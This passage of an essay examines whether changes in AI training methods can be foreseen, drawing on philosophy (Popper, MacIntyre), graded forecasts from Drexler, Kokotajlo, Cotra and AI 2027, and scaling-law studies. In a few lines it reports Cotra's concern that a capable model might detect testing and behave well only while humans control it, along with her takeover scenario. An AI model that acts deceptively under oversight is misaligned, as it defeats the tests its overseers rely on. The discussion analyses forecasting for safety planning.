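Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born moral philosopher, gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub. In doing so, the forecaster has invented the wheel, so nobody can invent it later. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists essentially in working out a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to include the concept.

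This argument works well for a forecast that specifies the invention. But the same Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Of the five questions of foresight, MacIntyre rules out answering the recipe question in advance when the recipe depends on a radically new concept, and the family question only when the family itself is radically new.

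Another argument is that even a forecaster with all the necessary concepts would lack the evidence to predict a discovery. Virmajoki (2023) sets it out in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* and credits a similar argument, published in 1973, to the historian and philosopher of science Maurice Finocchiaro. Suppose a theory $T$ implies some discovery $D$. If we do not yet believe $D$, we cannot have enough justification for $T$, because anyone with good reason to believe $T$ would also believe what follows from it. Once we have found $D$, we may well accept $T$ because of it, but by then it is too late to predict $D$.

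AI methods fit this version much better than MacIntyre's. In 2022 a researcher could easily have understood the sentence "reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers will teach large language models to reason", but lacked good evidence that it was true. The strongest evidence would be a model trained this way that reasoned well.

The trouble is that the argument treats justification as something we either have or don't have. If $T$ implies $D$, then probability theory requires only that

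$$P(D)\ge P(T)$$

A researcher who gave the theory a 30% chance in 2022 therefore had to give the discovery at least a 30% chance. That forecast is useful, since a safety team might reasonably prepare for something that likely. Finocchiaro's argument may rule out well-founded certainty about a discovery, but planners can use forecasts without it, as they usually have to.

### What the arguments leave open

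Popper's second premise may be true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that he defines future knowledge as knowledge people do not have now. This definition implies that nobody has future knowledge now, but not that anyone will gain any later. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor is right that students can't know the answers to such questions, but has not shown that the exam contains any.

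Virmajoki argues that arguments of this kind assume fairly radical changes in our knowledge. If our present theories were secure, we could safely use them to predict the future. He doesn't deny that radical change may come, but says we should investigate how much science can change and why. Mises Wire is willing to bet that unforeseen knowledge will keep shaping history, as it has in the past. That bet looks good for AI development practice, given how often methods changed between 2018 and 2026. But it rests on a track record, so it can't give the third step the logical certainty that Popper wanted.

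Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a different objection. He argued that social, economic and technological development are all unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet we still plan for climate change, and that forecasting AI is harder than forecasting the climate but not a different kind of problem. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay defending Popper, replies that climate forecasts depend on physical laws such as the greenhouse effect, which hold everywhere and always, whereas AI forecasts depend on trends, which can stop. The distinction is sound, but the essay uses it against prophecy about humanity's distant future. It accepts extrapolating trends as long as people don't do so arbitrarily far, and a planner working on a three-year rule for AI companies may need no more than that.

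Virmajoki also doubts that exact results are the most important thing to know about the future of science. Governments fund expensive experiments in fusion power without being able to predict whether it will be commercially useful, but they can expect, with some confidence, to learn the answer from the experiments. A regulator could use the same kind of knowledge about AI. Even if nobody knows whether agents that learn from months of experience will work well, the regulator can find out who is running the experiments and ask for the results.

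His remaining reply is that we can map possible futures without predicting which one will happen. He would begin with a general account of how science develops and fill in possible details. On Thomas Kuhn's account, for example, a "paradigm" guides a field until it fails to solve important problems and a revolution replaces it with another. One can then ask which of today's paradigms might be replaced, and what researchers would do next. He recommends using many such accounts, including conflicting ones, because the aim is to be ready for several outcomes.

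A rough map for AI could use the three budgets in Qiu's notation, which cover training, computation at the moment of decision, and context. Someone drafting a rule about testing could ask, for each budget, whether the rule would still work if most future gains came from that one. In 2023, this would have exposed the weakness of a rule tied only to training computation, even if no one had predicted o1.

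However, a map can include only the branches its makers can think of. Virmajoki's *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future* (2022) examines this limit on our ability to conceive of future possibilities. Mapping therefore reduces the number of failures that planners cannot list, but it does not make MacIntyre's radically new concepts any easier to predict.

### Inventing a method and selecting a known one

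Some changes in AI practice did not depend on a radically new concept. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, but the idea was decades old. In 1950 Alan Turing published a paper proposing that engineers build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. (Popper credited the technique of his fuller proof to a personal communication from Turing in about the same year.) By the end of the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a draughts program that improved by playing against itself.

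Tree search, in which a program explores the possible next steps and then the steps that could follow each of them, is about as old. Claude Shannon described it for chess in 1950. Learning after deployment also has a long history. By 1989 psychologists had shown that a neural network taught a new task could abruptly forget an old one, and this forgetting is still a central difficulty for systems meant to keep learning.

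MacIntyre's argument does not apply to any of these. A forecaster who predicted in 2020 that developers would use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason would not have had to invent reinforcement learning, because it already existed. The difficulty was in selecting it, which meant finding out which of the many known ideas would work on large models at an acceptable cost. Inventing a method, by contrast, means forming an idea that nobody has had before.

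Prompting supports MacIntyre's argument better. A forecaster who predicted in 2015 that people would give a model new tasks by typing a few worked examples would have had to describe the technique, and describing it is most of inventing it. But programs that predicted text already existed, and people have always taught one another by example. The concept was new but not radically new, and somebody could have thought of it early.

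Inventing a method is also hard to distinguish from selecting one when developers combine old parts. GRPO was a new algorithm in 2024, but researchers had been comparing rewards with an average for decades. Whether a planner needed to foresee GRPO depends on the plan. A rule covering any training against automatic checks would apply to GRPO without mentioning it. A rule requiring developers to inspect the separate model that supplies the expected reward would fail, because GRPO has no such model.

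A list of known ideas is not a forecast either. If a developer can use or leave out each of twenty techniques, there are $2^{20}$ possible combinations, or more than a million. Most would be useless, but someone still has to find the good ones.

A 1959 review of Popper's book in Partisan Review called his argument inconclusive. It argued that scientific knowledge influences history only once society accepts it, which happens when the knowledge fits society's needs and capabilities. The reviewer thought these needs and capabilities gave some ground for prediction because they show up as observable trends. In AI, the needs include demand from customers who will pay for working software, and the capabilities include models that sometimes succeed at writing it. An observer can follow both to see that conditions are becoming favourable for a family of methods, but when several ideas are ready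 at once, the trends may not show which will prevail.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend raised a harder problem, which Virmajoki describes by drawing on a summary by Jamie Shaw. Researchers use current knowledge to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing, but pursuing it may overturn the standards they used. In that case, the right standards become available only afterwards. Galileo's research, for example, did not fit the accepted knowledge of his time, and a sensible committee might have turned it down.

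Long reasoning similarly looked unpromising until developers trained models to use it. Feyerabend's point is therefore a problem for predicting selection as well as invention. It shows that judgements about which ideas are promising can go badly wrong, but not that they always do. Virmajoki notes that decision-makers seem to have had some success at identifying good science in particular contexts.

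### What only an experiment can settle

Tree search illustrates how little logic alone can help predict which methods will be selected. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used it to look for proofs written in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek's team tried tree search while developing R1 and reported that it did not succeed. Text offers vastly more possible continuations than a board game does, and the team found it difficult to train a model to judge which partial answers were promising. Nobody could have deduced both outcomes from the concept of tree search, so people had to try it on each kind of problem.

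The strong reading therefore fails for most of the changes described so far, because the ideas already existed and a team with enough money and computation could have learned sooner whether they worked. The weak reading, that nobody has yet specified such changes reliably, needs different support, and the cost of informative experiments provides some.

A small-scale experiment can give the wrong answer. DeepSeek's early trials on small models would have persuaded a cautious observer that pure reinforcement learning did not teach reasoning. When a method works only near full scale, the decisive test costs nearly as much as using the method, and the result comes shortly before the product. Popper's machine also produces its answer too late, but its delay is logically unavoidable, whereas a richer or more patient experimenter can shorten this one.

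Small experiments are sometimes much more informative. Shen and colleagues could largely tell from their chess models' pretraining which would do best after reinforcement learning. A developer with a similar result for language models could discard weak candidates before paying for expensive reinforcement learning. But the chess models all went through the same post-training recipe, so the result helps predict which model will do well with a known method. It doesn't help a developer choose between that method and one that nobody has tried at scale.

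The people who run the decisive experiment learn the answer first, and they may keep it to themselves. OpenAI kept its recipe for o1 private, and DeepSeek did not publish one that achieved comparable results until January 2025. A legislator who waited for a public recipe before drafting a rule about reasoning models would have started about four months after the first such model went on sale.

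## What forecasters foresaw about AI methods, and what they missed

The weak reading of the third step is that nobody has yet specified changes in AI practice reliably and in time. We can test this with forecasts that were published before the change and described methods as well as results. Five well-known forecasts published between 2019 and 2025 meet both conditions.

### One general model instead of many specialised ones

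In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to take the form of a growing collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, which together could eventually do almost any task. He argued against the picture many people had at the time, of a single agent pursuing its own goals. One of the services would be developing new services, so AI would gradually take over the work of AI research. Agents would be one kind of product among many. One chapter is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

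OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month later. After GPT-4 came out, Drexler reviewed his own report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He concluded that his abstract model still fitted quite well, but that large language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single model could translate, summarise, hold a conversation and write code.

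In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 assessment (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services), Matthew Barnett used invented numbers to show how a general model could change the pace of automation. If automating each task in the economy cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable tasks and work slowly through the rest. If instead a general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each task cost another $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but each later one would cost only $1 billion. Automating ten tasks would then cost about $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, and automation could spread quite suddenly. Only a few companies could afford to build the general model, and a flaw in it might carry over to every product that others built on it.

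Barnett excuses Drexler because Drexler's report appeared only months after researchers began to popularise fine-tuning language models. There was some evidence by then, since people were already adapting BERT to many tasks, but it was much harder to see how far the approach would go. A planner who followed Drexler would have prepared to oversee thousands of separately trained systems, and might have neglected the few developers whose models everyone else adapts.

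Drexler did better on training. He expected machine learning to produce models that predict what people approve of and that could guide other AI systems. The reward models that OpenAI used for InstructGPT three years later were close to this. His chapter title about agents looks worse in 2026, and by 2023 he had conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But a coding agent that stops when it has finished its task could arguably count as one of his services, so it is hard to say how wrong he was.

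### Thinking for longer and acting as agents

On August 6, 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could think of, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, and so on.

In the story, developers soon turn models that predict text into chatbots. By 2024 some programs have a model write "notes-to-self" as it works, but the model gets distracted and starts writing gibberish. In 2025 developers lose interest in making models bigger and are excited instead about "making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before giving their answers". A bureaucracy here is a set of model calls that can pass work to one another, much like the scaffolding of today's agents. AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026.

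In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview about the results of his predictions, Kokotajlo said he had basically foreseen the moves from predicting text to generating it, then to chains of thought and then to agents. He said he did this by asking, for each technology, what the obvious next step would be once people had it.

This claim seems fair, and it is the best evidence that someone could have foreseen reasoning models. Kokotajlo described this family of models in 2021, three years before OpenAI released o1. A planner who believed him then could have written a rule requiring testers to let a model think for as long as its users would, which would have been very useful in 2024.

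Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) also expected models to think for much longer and to work more like remote colleagues than chatbots. He suggested that some reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and to catch their own mistakes. This is close to OpenAI's o1, but o1 appeared only three months later, and Aschenbrenner had recently worked at OpenAI. His forecast is therefore weak evidence of what someone outside the AI companies could have foreseen, or what anyone could have foreseen several years ahead.

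*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, has the same problem of short notice. For 2025 it described computer-using assistants that few people adopt, and coding agents that make large changes on their own. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, counts both as broadly right. But the scenario mentions Operator, an agent that OpenAI had already released, so the forecast was about how a known kind of product would spread, which is easier to predict than a new kind.

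### What the models would learn from

A forecaster can foresee that developers will use reinforcement learning to train agents without knowing what will supply the rewards. *What 2026 looks like* predicted that games would. In its scenario, developers build a website for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and a million people play on it. The developers train a system built around a large pretrained model on these games until it plays as well as human experts. They then use the same technology to train models on more games and to build AI assistants.

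Kokotajlo told Collier that this part was "totally wrong". Developers instead built custom training environments out of mathematics, coding and web research problems. Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy well, appeared in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted, but developers did not arrive at agents that way. He also admitted that he had not calculated whether video games would be worth the money. Processing video is expensive, and a company would not earn much more from a chatbot that could play Minecraft with its users.

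Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, came closer. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) described a method she called *human feedback on diverse tasks*. A model first learns to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains it on a wide variety of difficult tasks, from playing games to writing software. Cotra thought a team with enough money and computation could start right away, because the method combined techniques developers already used.

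She expected some rewards to come from automatic checks, such as whether a program compiles, but wrote in a footnote that she expected "human feedback to be especially important". For mathematics puzzles, she imagined that people would judge how close an answer was to correct and that faster answers would earn a larger reward. DeepSeek's reasoning models learned mathematics from automatic checks instead. Reasoning models also improved by writing more before they answered, which a reward for speed could have discouraged.

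Cotra therefore predicted the right parts of training in roughly the right order, but with the wrong emphasis. This would have mattered to someone planning to make training safer by improving the instructions given to human judges, because most of the new reasoning ability came from a part of training that had no human judges.

A machine-learning researcher replied to Cotra that her method had almost no chance of producing a system that could do all the tasks in scientific research. The researcher argued that research offers few clear rewards, that a project may last a very long time, and that people find it hard to tell whether a new idea is good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had worked on short, restricted tasks with frequent and accurate feedback, so the researcher expected that several fundamental breakthroughs would be needed. Most academics the researcher had spoken to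 apparently agreed.

One person replied that the same reasoning, applied when the transformer (the design behind modern language models) was new, would have ruled out many tasks that language models could do five years later. The researcher reasonably answered that this objection would count against any claim that a breakthrough is necessary. Another person replied that the problem with feedback need not arise in fields such as mathematics, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That commenter had identified the condition that makes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards possible, about two years before o1.

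The researcher's conclusion is still open, since nobody has yet built a system that does all of scientific research by itself. But the argument about scarce rewards now looks weaker, because R1-Zero became much better at mathematics even though it was rewarded for correctness only at the end of each answer. The researcher may have underestimated the method because the evidence came from weaker models, as happened with the early experiments on long reasoning. The argument about long projects and hard-to-judge ideas has held up better.

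### Dates and pace

Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. An independent assessment, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), checked 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024, on subjects from chatbots to computer chips. Its yearly figures add up to 19 totally correct predictions, nine ambiguous or partly correct ones, and seven wrong ones. The totally correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024.

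These numbers are small, but they decline as forecasts look further ahead, as one would expect. The wrong predictions for 2024 included claims that the chip shortage would ease and that nobody would train a substantially bigger model that year.

AI Futures Project measured the pace of AI progress against its scenario, AI 2027. It compared the actual change in a quantity with the change forecast for that date, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. It found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the forecast pace. A preliminary figure from July 2026 was 75%.

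The overall figure is an average of results that varied widely between predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. AI's speed-up of AI research fell behind schedule, mainly because the authors later lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% for 2025, but the authors thought this gave too much weight to computation, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions.

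These percentages give little information about methods. Perhaps the clearest forecast about methods for 2025 was that developers would keep updating their models, making "finishes training" "a bit of a misnomer". The authors count this as correct because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably different continuations of one base model, though they note that the shared base model is an outsiders' guess that nobody has confirmed.

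AI 2027's boldest forecasts about methods concern 2027, so nobody can grade them yet. In the scenario, models begin to reason in internal signals instead of written words, and AI agents take over most of the work of AI research. If models did stop reasoning in words, developers who rely on reading a model's chain of thought would need another safeguard. Slower progress would only delay such a change, and even a perfect forecast of the pace of progress would not show that the change was coming. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI 2027 forecasts fewer years ahead than his 2021 essay did, but has to get more technological changes right.

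Expert surveys don't help much with foreseeing AI methods either, because few of their questions are about methods. In the AI 2025 forecasting survey, which AI Futures Project used for comparison, participants predicted a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025 (the actual score was 81%) and underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Nearly all the AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert surveys also concern scores, dates or economic effects.

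There are good reasons for this. A forecasting question needs an answer that everyone will accept when the date arrives, and companies often keep their methods secret. Even after 2025 ended, AI Futures Project could only guess that no company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's. Someone also has to think of a method before asking about it, which is MacIntyre's problem with the wheel again. Broader questions would avoid that problem. For example, a survey could ask what share of training computation will go to reinforcement learning in two years, provided companies agreed to publish the figure.

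### Consequences, and the grades together

Kokotajlo described propaganda at greater length than any other consequence. In his story, by 2026 people in different political camps use separate parts of the internet, each with its own AI-driven censorship and persuasion. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about this, but that he was still unsure how large the real effect was, because people who run networks of automated accounts don't publish their results.

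He did much better on safety research. In his story, researchers set up artificial situations in which a model could gain by acting treacherously, and the results are so confusing that people can use them to support almost any conclusion. Collier agreed that this happened a lot in 2025.

Cotra expected ordinary safety work to remove all the bad behaviour that testers could find. She feared that a sufficiently capable model would understand how people were testing it and behave well only while people were in control. We can't grade her prediction that there would be a takeover attempt if companies raced ahead with only basic precautions and the training method worked at much larger scale. But she explained how a change in what models understand could make a familiar test less informative, and planners need more forecasts like this.

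The table gives grades on the five questions of foresight. "Open" means that the relevant date or conditions have not arrived.

| Forecast | That practice would change | Family | Recipe | Date | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 2019 | Yes | Partly: models of human approval and AI-assisted research, but not one general model for many tasks | No | No dates for methods | Partly: expected many separate systems |
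| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Yes | Yes: chatbots, longer reasoning and agents | Mostly no: games in place of mathematics and code | Within about a year for reasoning and agents | Mixed: right about confusing safety tests, wrong about propaganda |
| Cotra, 2022 | Yes, mainly through wider use of known techniques | Yes: reinforcement learning on varied tasks after pretraining | Partly: too much weight on human feedback | No date for the method | Open |
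| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes | Yes, three months before o1 | Only a sketch | Roughly right, at very short notice | Open |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Yes | Yes for 2025, when the products already existed; open for 2027 | Open | 65% of the forecast pace in 2025 | Mostly open |

These forecasters were clearly better at predicting families of methods than specific recipes. Four of the five correctly named an important family, and Drexler was partly right, but none published a procedure that a team could have followed to build a reasoning model. Only Kokotajlo predicted, several years ahead, when new families would appear. Forecasts about consequences are the hardest to compare because many are still unresolved.

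The weak reading of the third step therefore holds for recipes but is too sweeping for families. Someone described the family of reasoning models early enough for even a fairly slow legislature to plan for it.

### Hindsight, wording and fame

Knowing what happened makes it easier to find matches in a forecast. "Notes-to-self" now reads like a description of chain of thought, but in Kokotajlo's story the technique mostly disappointed. When Collier asked, Kokotajlo could not remember whether anyone was already working on bureaucracies when he wrote about them. If people were, he was partly selecting a known idea, which is still useful.

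In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook how hard it would have been to plan with Kokotajlo's forecast in 2021. The passage about longer-running models, which turned out to be right, was in the same essay as passages about a Diplomacy craze and a religious coalition with its own email service and payment processor. Nothing marked the first as more reliable than the others, and Kokotajlo warned that he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story.

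Vague wording can also make a forecast hard to grade. Barnett credited Drexler with predicting that we would have millions of AIs and not one huge system acting "as a unified entity". In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Kokotajlo replied that this was false. He argued that all the copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and largely the same values, and that three big companies with three big models looked nothing like Drexler's economy of separate services. Barnett answered that GPT-4 did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals, so it was the kind of bounded service Drexler had described. They agreed on nearly all the facts about GPT-4 but disagreed about whether the forecast was right. Barnett admitted that "unified entity", a phrase from his own summary of Drexler's view, was ambiguous.

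AI 2027 has the same weakness in places. The AI 2027 team gave itself credit for predicting that developers would update models "frequently". One reader had taken the word to mean something more like daily or weekly retraining, and would have graded the prediction B or B-minus.

People are more likely to grade a forecast that succeeded, because success draws attention to it. *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, sums up the 2021 essay as "He got it all right", then lists several things it got wrong. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of correctly guessing the next few families of methods, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them succeeded, and that person might become famous without any special skill.

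The real number of competitors was probably much smaller. Kokotajlo invited anyone who later criticised his accuracy to produce an equally detailed story that they had written in 2021, and very few people could. Some less famous forecasts do exist. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gives "probably D" to a 2022 prediction that a post written by AI with minimal prompting would get at least 30 upvotes on the website LessWrong. Kokotajlo had made a similar prediction for 2025, with a higher bar of 100 points, and doesn't think it came true either.

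AI 2027 is less subject to this kind of selection because it became famous before anybody could check its predictions. Its grade of 65% for pace is therefore a fairer measure of its authors' skill than the praise for the 2021 essay, although they graded themselves, as Drexler did.

The outside assessments of Aschenbrenner's essay also have limits. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gave no verdict on half of the eight major predictions it assessed, rating two as open and two as too early to grade. It rated three as on track and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis for *How did Leo do* (2026), another assessment of the essay.

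A planner can avoid some of these difficulties by looking for what several forecasts share. By the end of 2022, both Kokotajlo and Cotra had described developers using reinforcement learning to train pretrained models on long, varied tasks. They disagreed about whether games or human judges would matter most, and neither gave enough weight to automatic checks on mathematics and code. A rule covering all reinforcement learning, whatever supplied the rewards, would have worked despite these mistakes.

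## The objection that progress follows trends whatever the method

Suppose a government wants to know when AI systems will be able to do a week of programming work without help. It may not care whether developers get there through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or something nobody has tried yet. If the length of task that AI can finish has grown steadily through several changes of method, officials can extend the trend to predict the date. On this view, the third step of the argument may be true but matters little, because planners need to foresee what systems will be able to do, and they can already predict that from trends.

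The evidence for this objection begins with pretraining, where some forecasts are very accurate.

### Forecasting the loss

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers measure its error by the *loss*, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's error or score to the computation, data or parameters used. For loss and computation $C$, researchers often write

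$$L(C)=E+aC^{-b}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation the developer used, partly because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find $E$, $a$ and $b$ by fitting the curve to completed training runs.

In an invented example, $E=1.7$, $a=1$ and $b=0.1$, with $C$ measured in multiples of the smallest run. The smallest run has a loss of 2.70, a run ten times larger has 2.49, and one a hundred times larger has 2.33. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above 1.7. From these three runs, a developer could predict a loss of 2.20 for a run a thousand times larger than the smallest before paying for it.

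Real curves can predict nearly this well. In *Skaling* (2026), researchers set aside 112 expensive training runs, fitted several formulas to cheaper runs, and used them to predict the loss of the expensive ones. The best general formula was off by 0.6% on average. The widely used Chinchilla formula, named after a DeepMind model, had an error 3.9 times as large.

Forecasts are less reliable when they are based on very small training runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey which found that published scaling laws were hard to reproduce, and that those built from small models were unreliable. So the companies that can afford large runs can make the best forecasts, and a regulator without their data will do worse.

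### From loss to abilities

In the invented example, a fall in loss from 2.70 to 2.20 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 11% instead of 7%, but a planner can't work out from this whether the model can add numbers.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic made this gap the main subject of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that scaling laws had made large models a safer investment, which encouraged companies to build them quickly without knowing what the models would be able to do. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got it right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion 80%. DeepMind's Gopher improved similarly on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its versions below 6 billion parameters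 scored under 30%, little better than guessing, but the full model with 280 billion scored 60%.

Loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and addition is a tiny part of that text. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. They warned that harmful abilities might also be absent from small models and appear in large ones.

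Two years later, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) showed in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that some of these abilities were more predictable than they had looked. They collected the scores of 77 publicly available models on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills. Three measures that combined these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family of models, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation.

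They then used these measures to predict performance on harder tasks, fitting a curve to weaker models and checking it on stronger ones. This worked on several tasks that other researchers had thought unpredictable, including three-digit subtraction. A curve fitted to weaker models also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks that require many steps.

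Ruan and colleagues used models no larger than about 7 billion parameters to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would raise larger models' scores on school mathematics problems. This counts against the third step of the argument, because someone who knew of the method could have estimated from weak models how useful it would become.

But the agent forecast gave less warning than it may seem to, because the researchers needed GPT-4's scores on ordinary tests to predict its score as an agent. Anyone making the forecast before OpenAI trained GPT-4 would have had to predict those test scores first.

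Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on future models. The formulas did well on 20 new models collected up to September 1, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. OpenAI released o1 eleven days later. This was a fair test of whether the trend held for new models, but those models happened to predate the change in practice that matters most here.

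### Curves for reinforcement learning

Once developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, they needed scaling laws for that as well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and measured its progress on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. The share $R_C$ of attempts that were correct followed an S-shaped curve:

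$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The model starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$. It has made half its total gain when the computation $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply it improves. In the team's largest run, $B$ was about 1.7. At that value, the model has made 76% of its gain at $2C_{\text{mid}}$ and 91% at $4C_{\text{mid}}$.

The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run and estimated a ceiling of 0.645. When they fitted it to all 100,000 hours, they got 0.655. Three smaller runs of the same recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 either way, so the two estimates agree within that margin.

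The forecast depended on choosing the right kind of curve. A power law is the usual choice for pretraining, but fitting one to the same early data gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model could eventually solve everything. A planner who used the pretraining formula for the new kind of training would have been badly wrong.

The result also depended heavily on the method. Different recipes had different ceilings, and some that looked better early on were worse with more computation. Just computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a curve fitted before then would have predicted progress that didn't happen. These forecasts work well for a stable recipe that someone is already running, and they can help a developer choose among recipes it has tried.

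Forecasts from smaller models to larger ones also work, at least in mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters to predict how efficiently one with 72 billion would learn. The prediction closely matched the result, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models. But training on mathematics barely improved the models at programming or science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. A curve fitted to one skill may therefore be of little use for predicting another.

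In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how such forecasts fail. They trained one copy of a model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. After 200 training steps, they fitted each copy's scores with the S-shaped curve and with a straight line against the logarithm of computation, like the one that fitted the chess models of Shen and colleagues. Both fitted almost perfectly and were often hard to tell apart.

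The team then kept training to step 350, using nearly twice the computation. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The other copy's scores levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated them. A forecaster could not have known from the quality of the early fits which curve to trust. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but much less reliable for coding and planning.

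Shen and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. They used a straight line because the S-shaped curve flattens only after very long training, and without runs that long nobody can reliably estimate its ceiling.

These studies also extrapolate over rather short distances. Khatri and colleagues doubled the computation in their main test, and Cheng and colleagues nearly doubled it, whereas OpenAI increased it tenfold from o1 to o3, which is more than three doublings.

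### Trends across the whole industry

Someone who defends trend forecasts can accept all this and say that planners should ignore individual recipes. Some recipes will fail, but developers will drop those and use the ones that work, so the best available system may improve smoothly.

An index built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is consistent with this argument. It combines nearly 40 tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The rise is about 15 points a year when measured from April 2024.

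This line would have made a good forecast. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. A straight line from that score through GPT-5's, extended to June 2026, gives a predicted best score of about 162.4. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month, 162.5. The match is this close partly by luck, since the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and other starting points would give slightly different lines. Even so, a forecaster would not have needed to know how Anthropic would train the model.

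METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. The model's 50% *time horizon* is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Both trends are smooth, but they lead to very different plans. In a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to nearly four hours at the slower rate and about 17 hours at the faster one. After two years, it would be 13 hours at the slower rate and almost 300 at the faster one. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to only about a month of progress on the faster trend.

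### How a change of method bends the line

The two doubling times point to the main problem with the objection, which is that the trend itself changed at about the same time as practice. Epoch AI dates a speed-up of about 90% in its index to April 2024, and a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Reasoning models arrived that same year.

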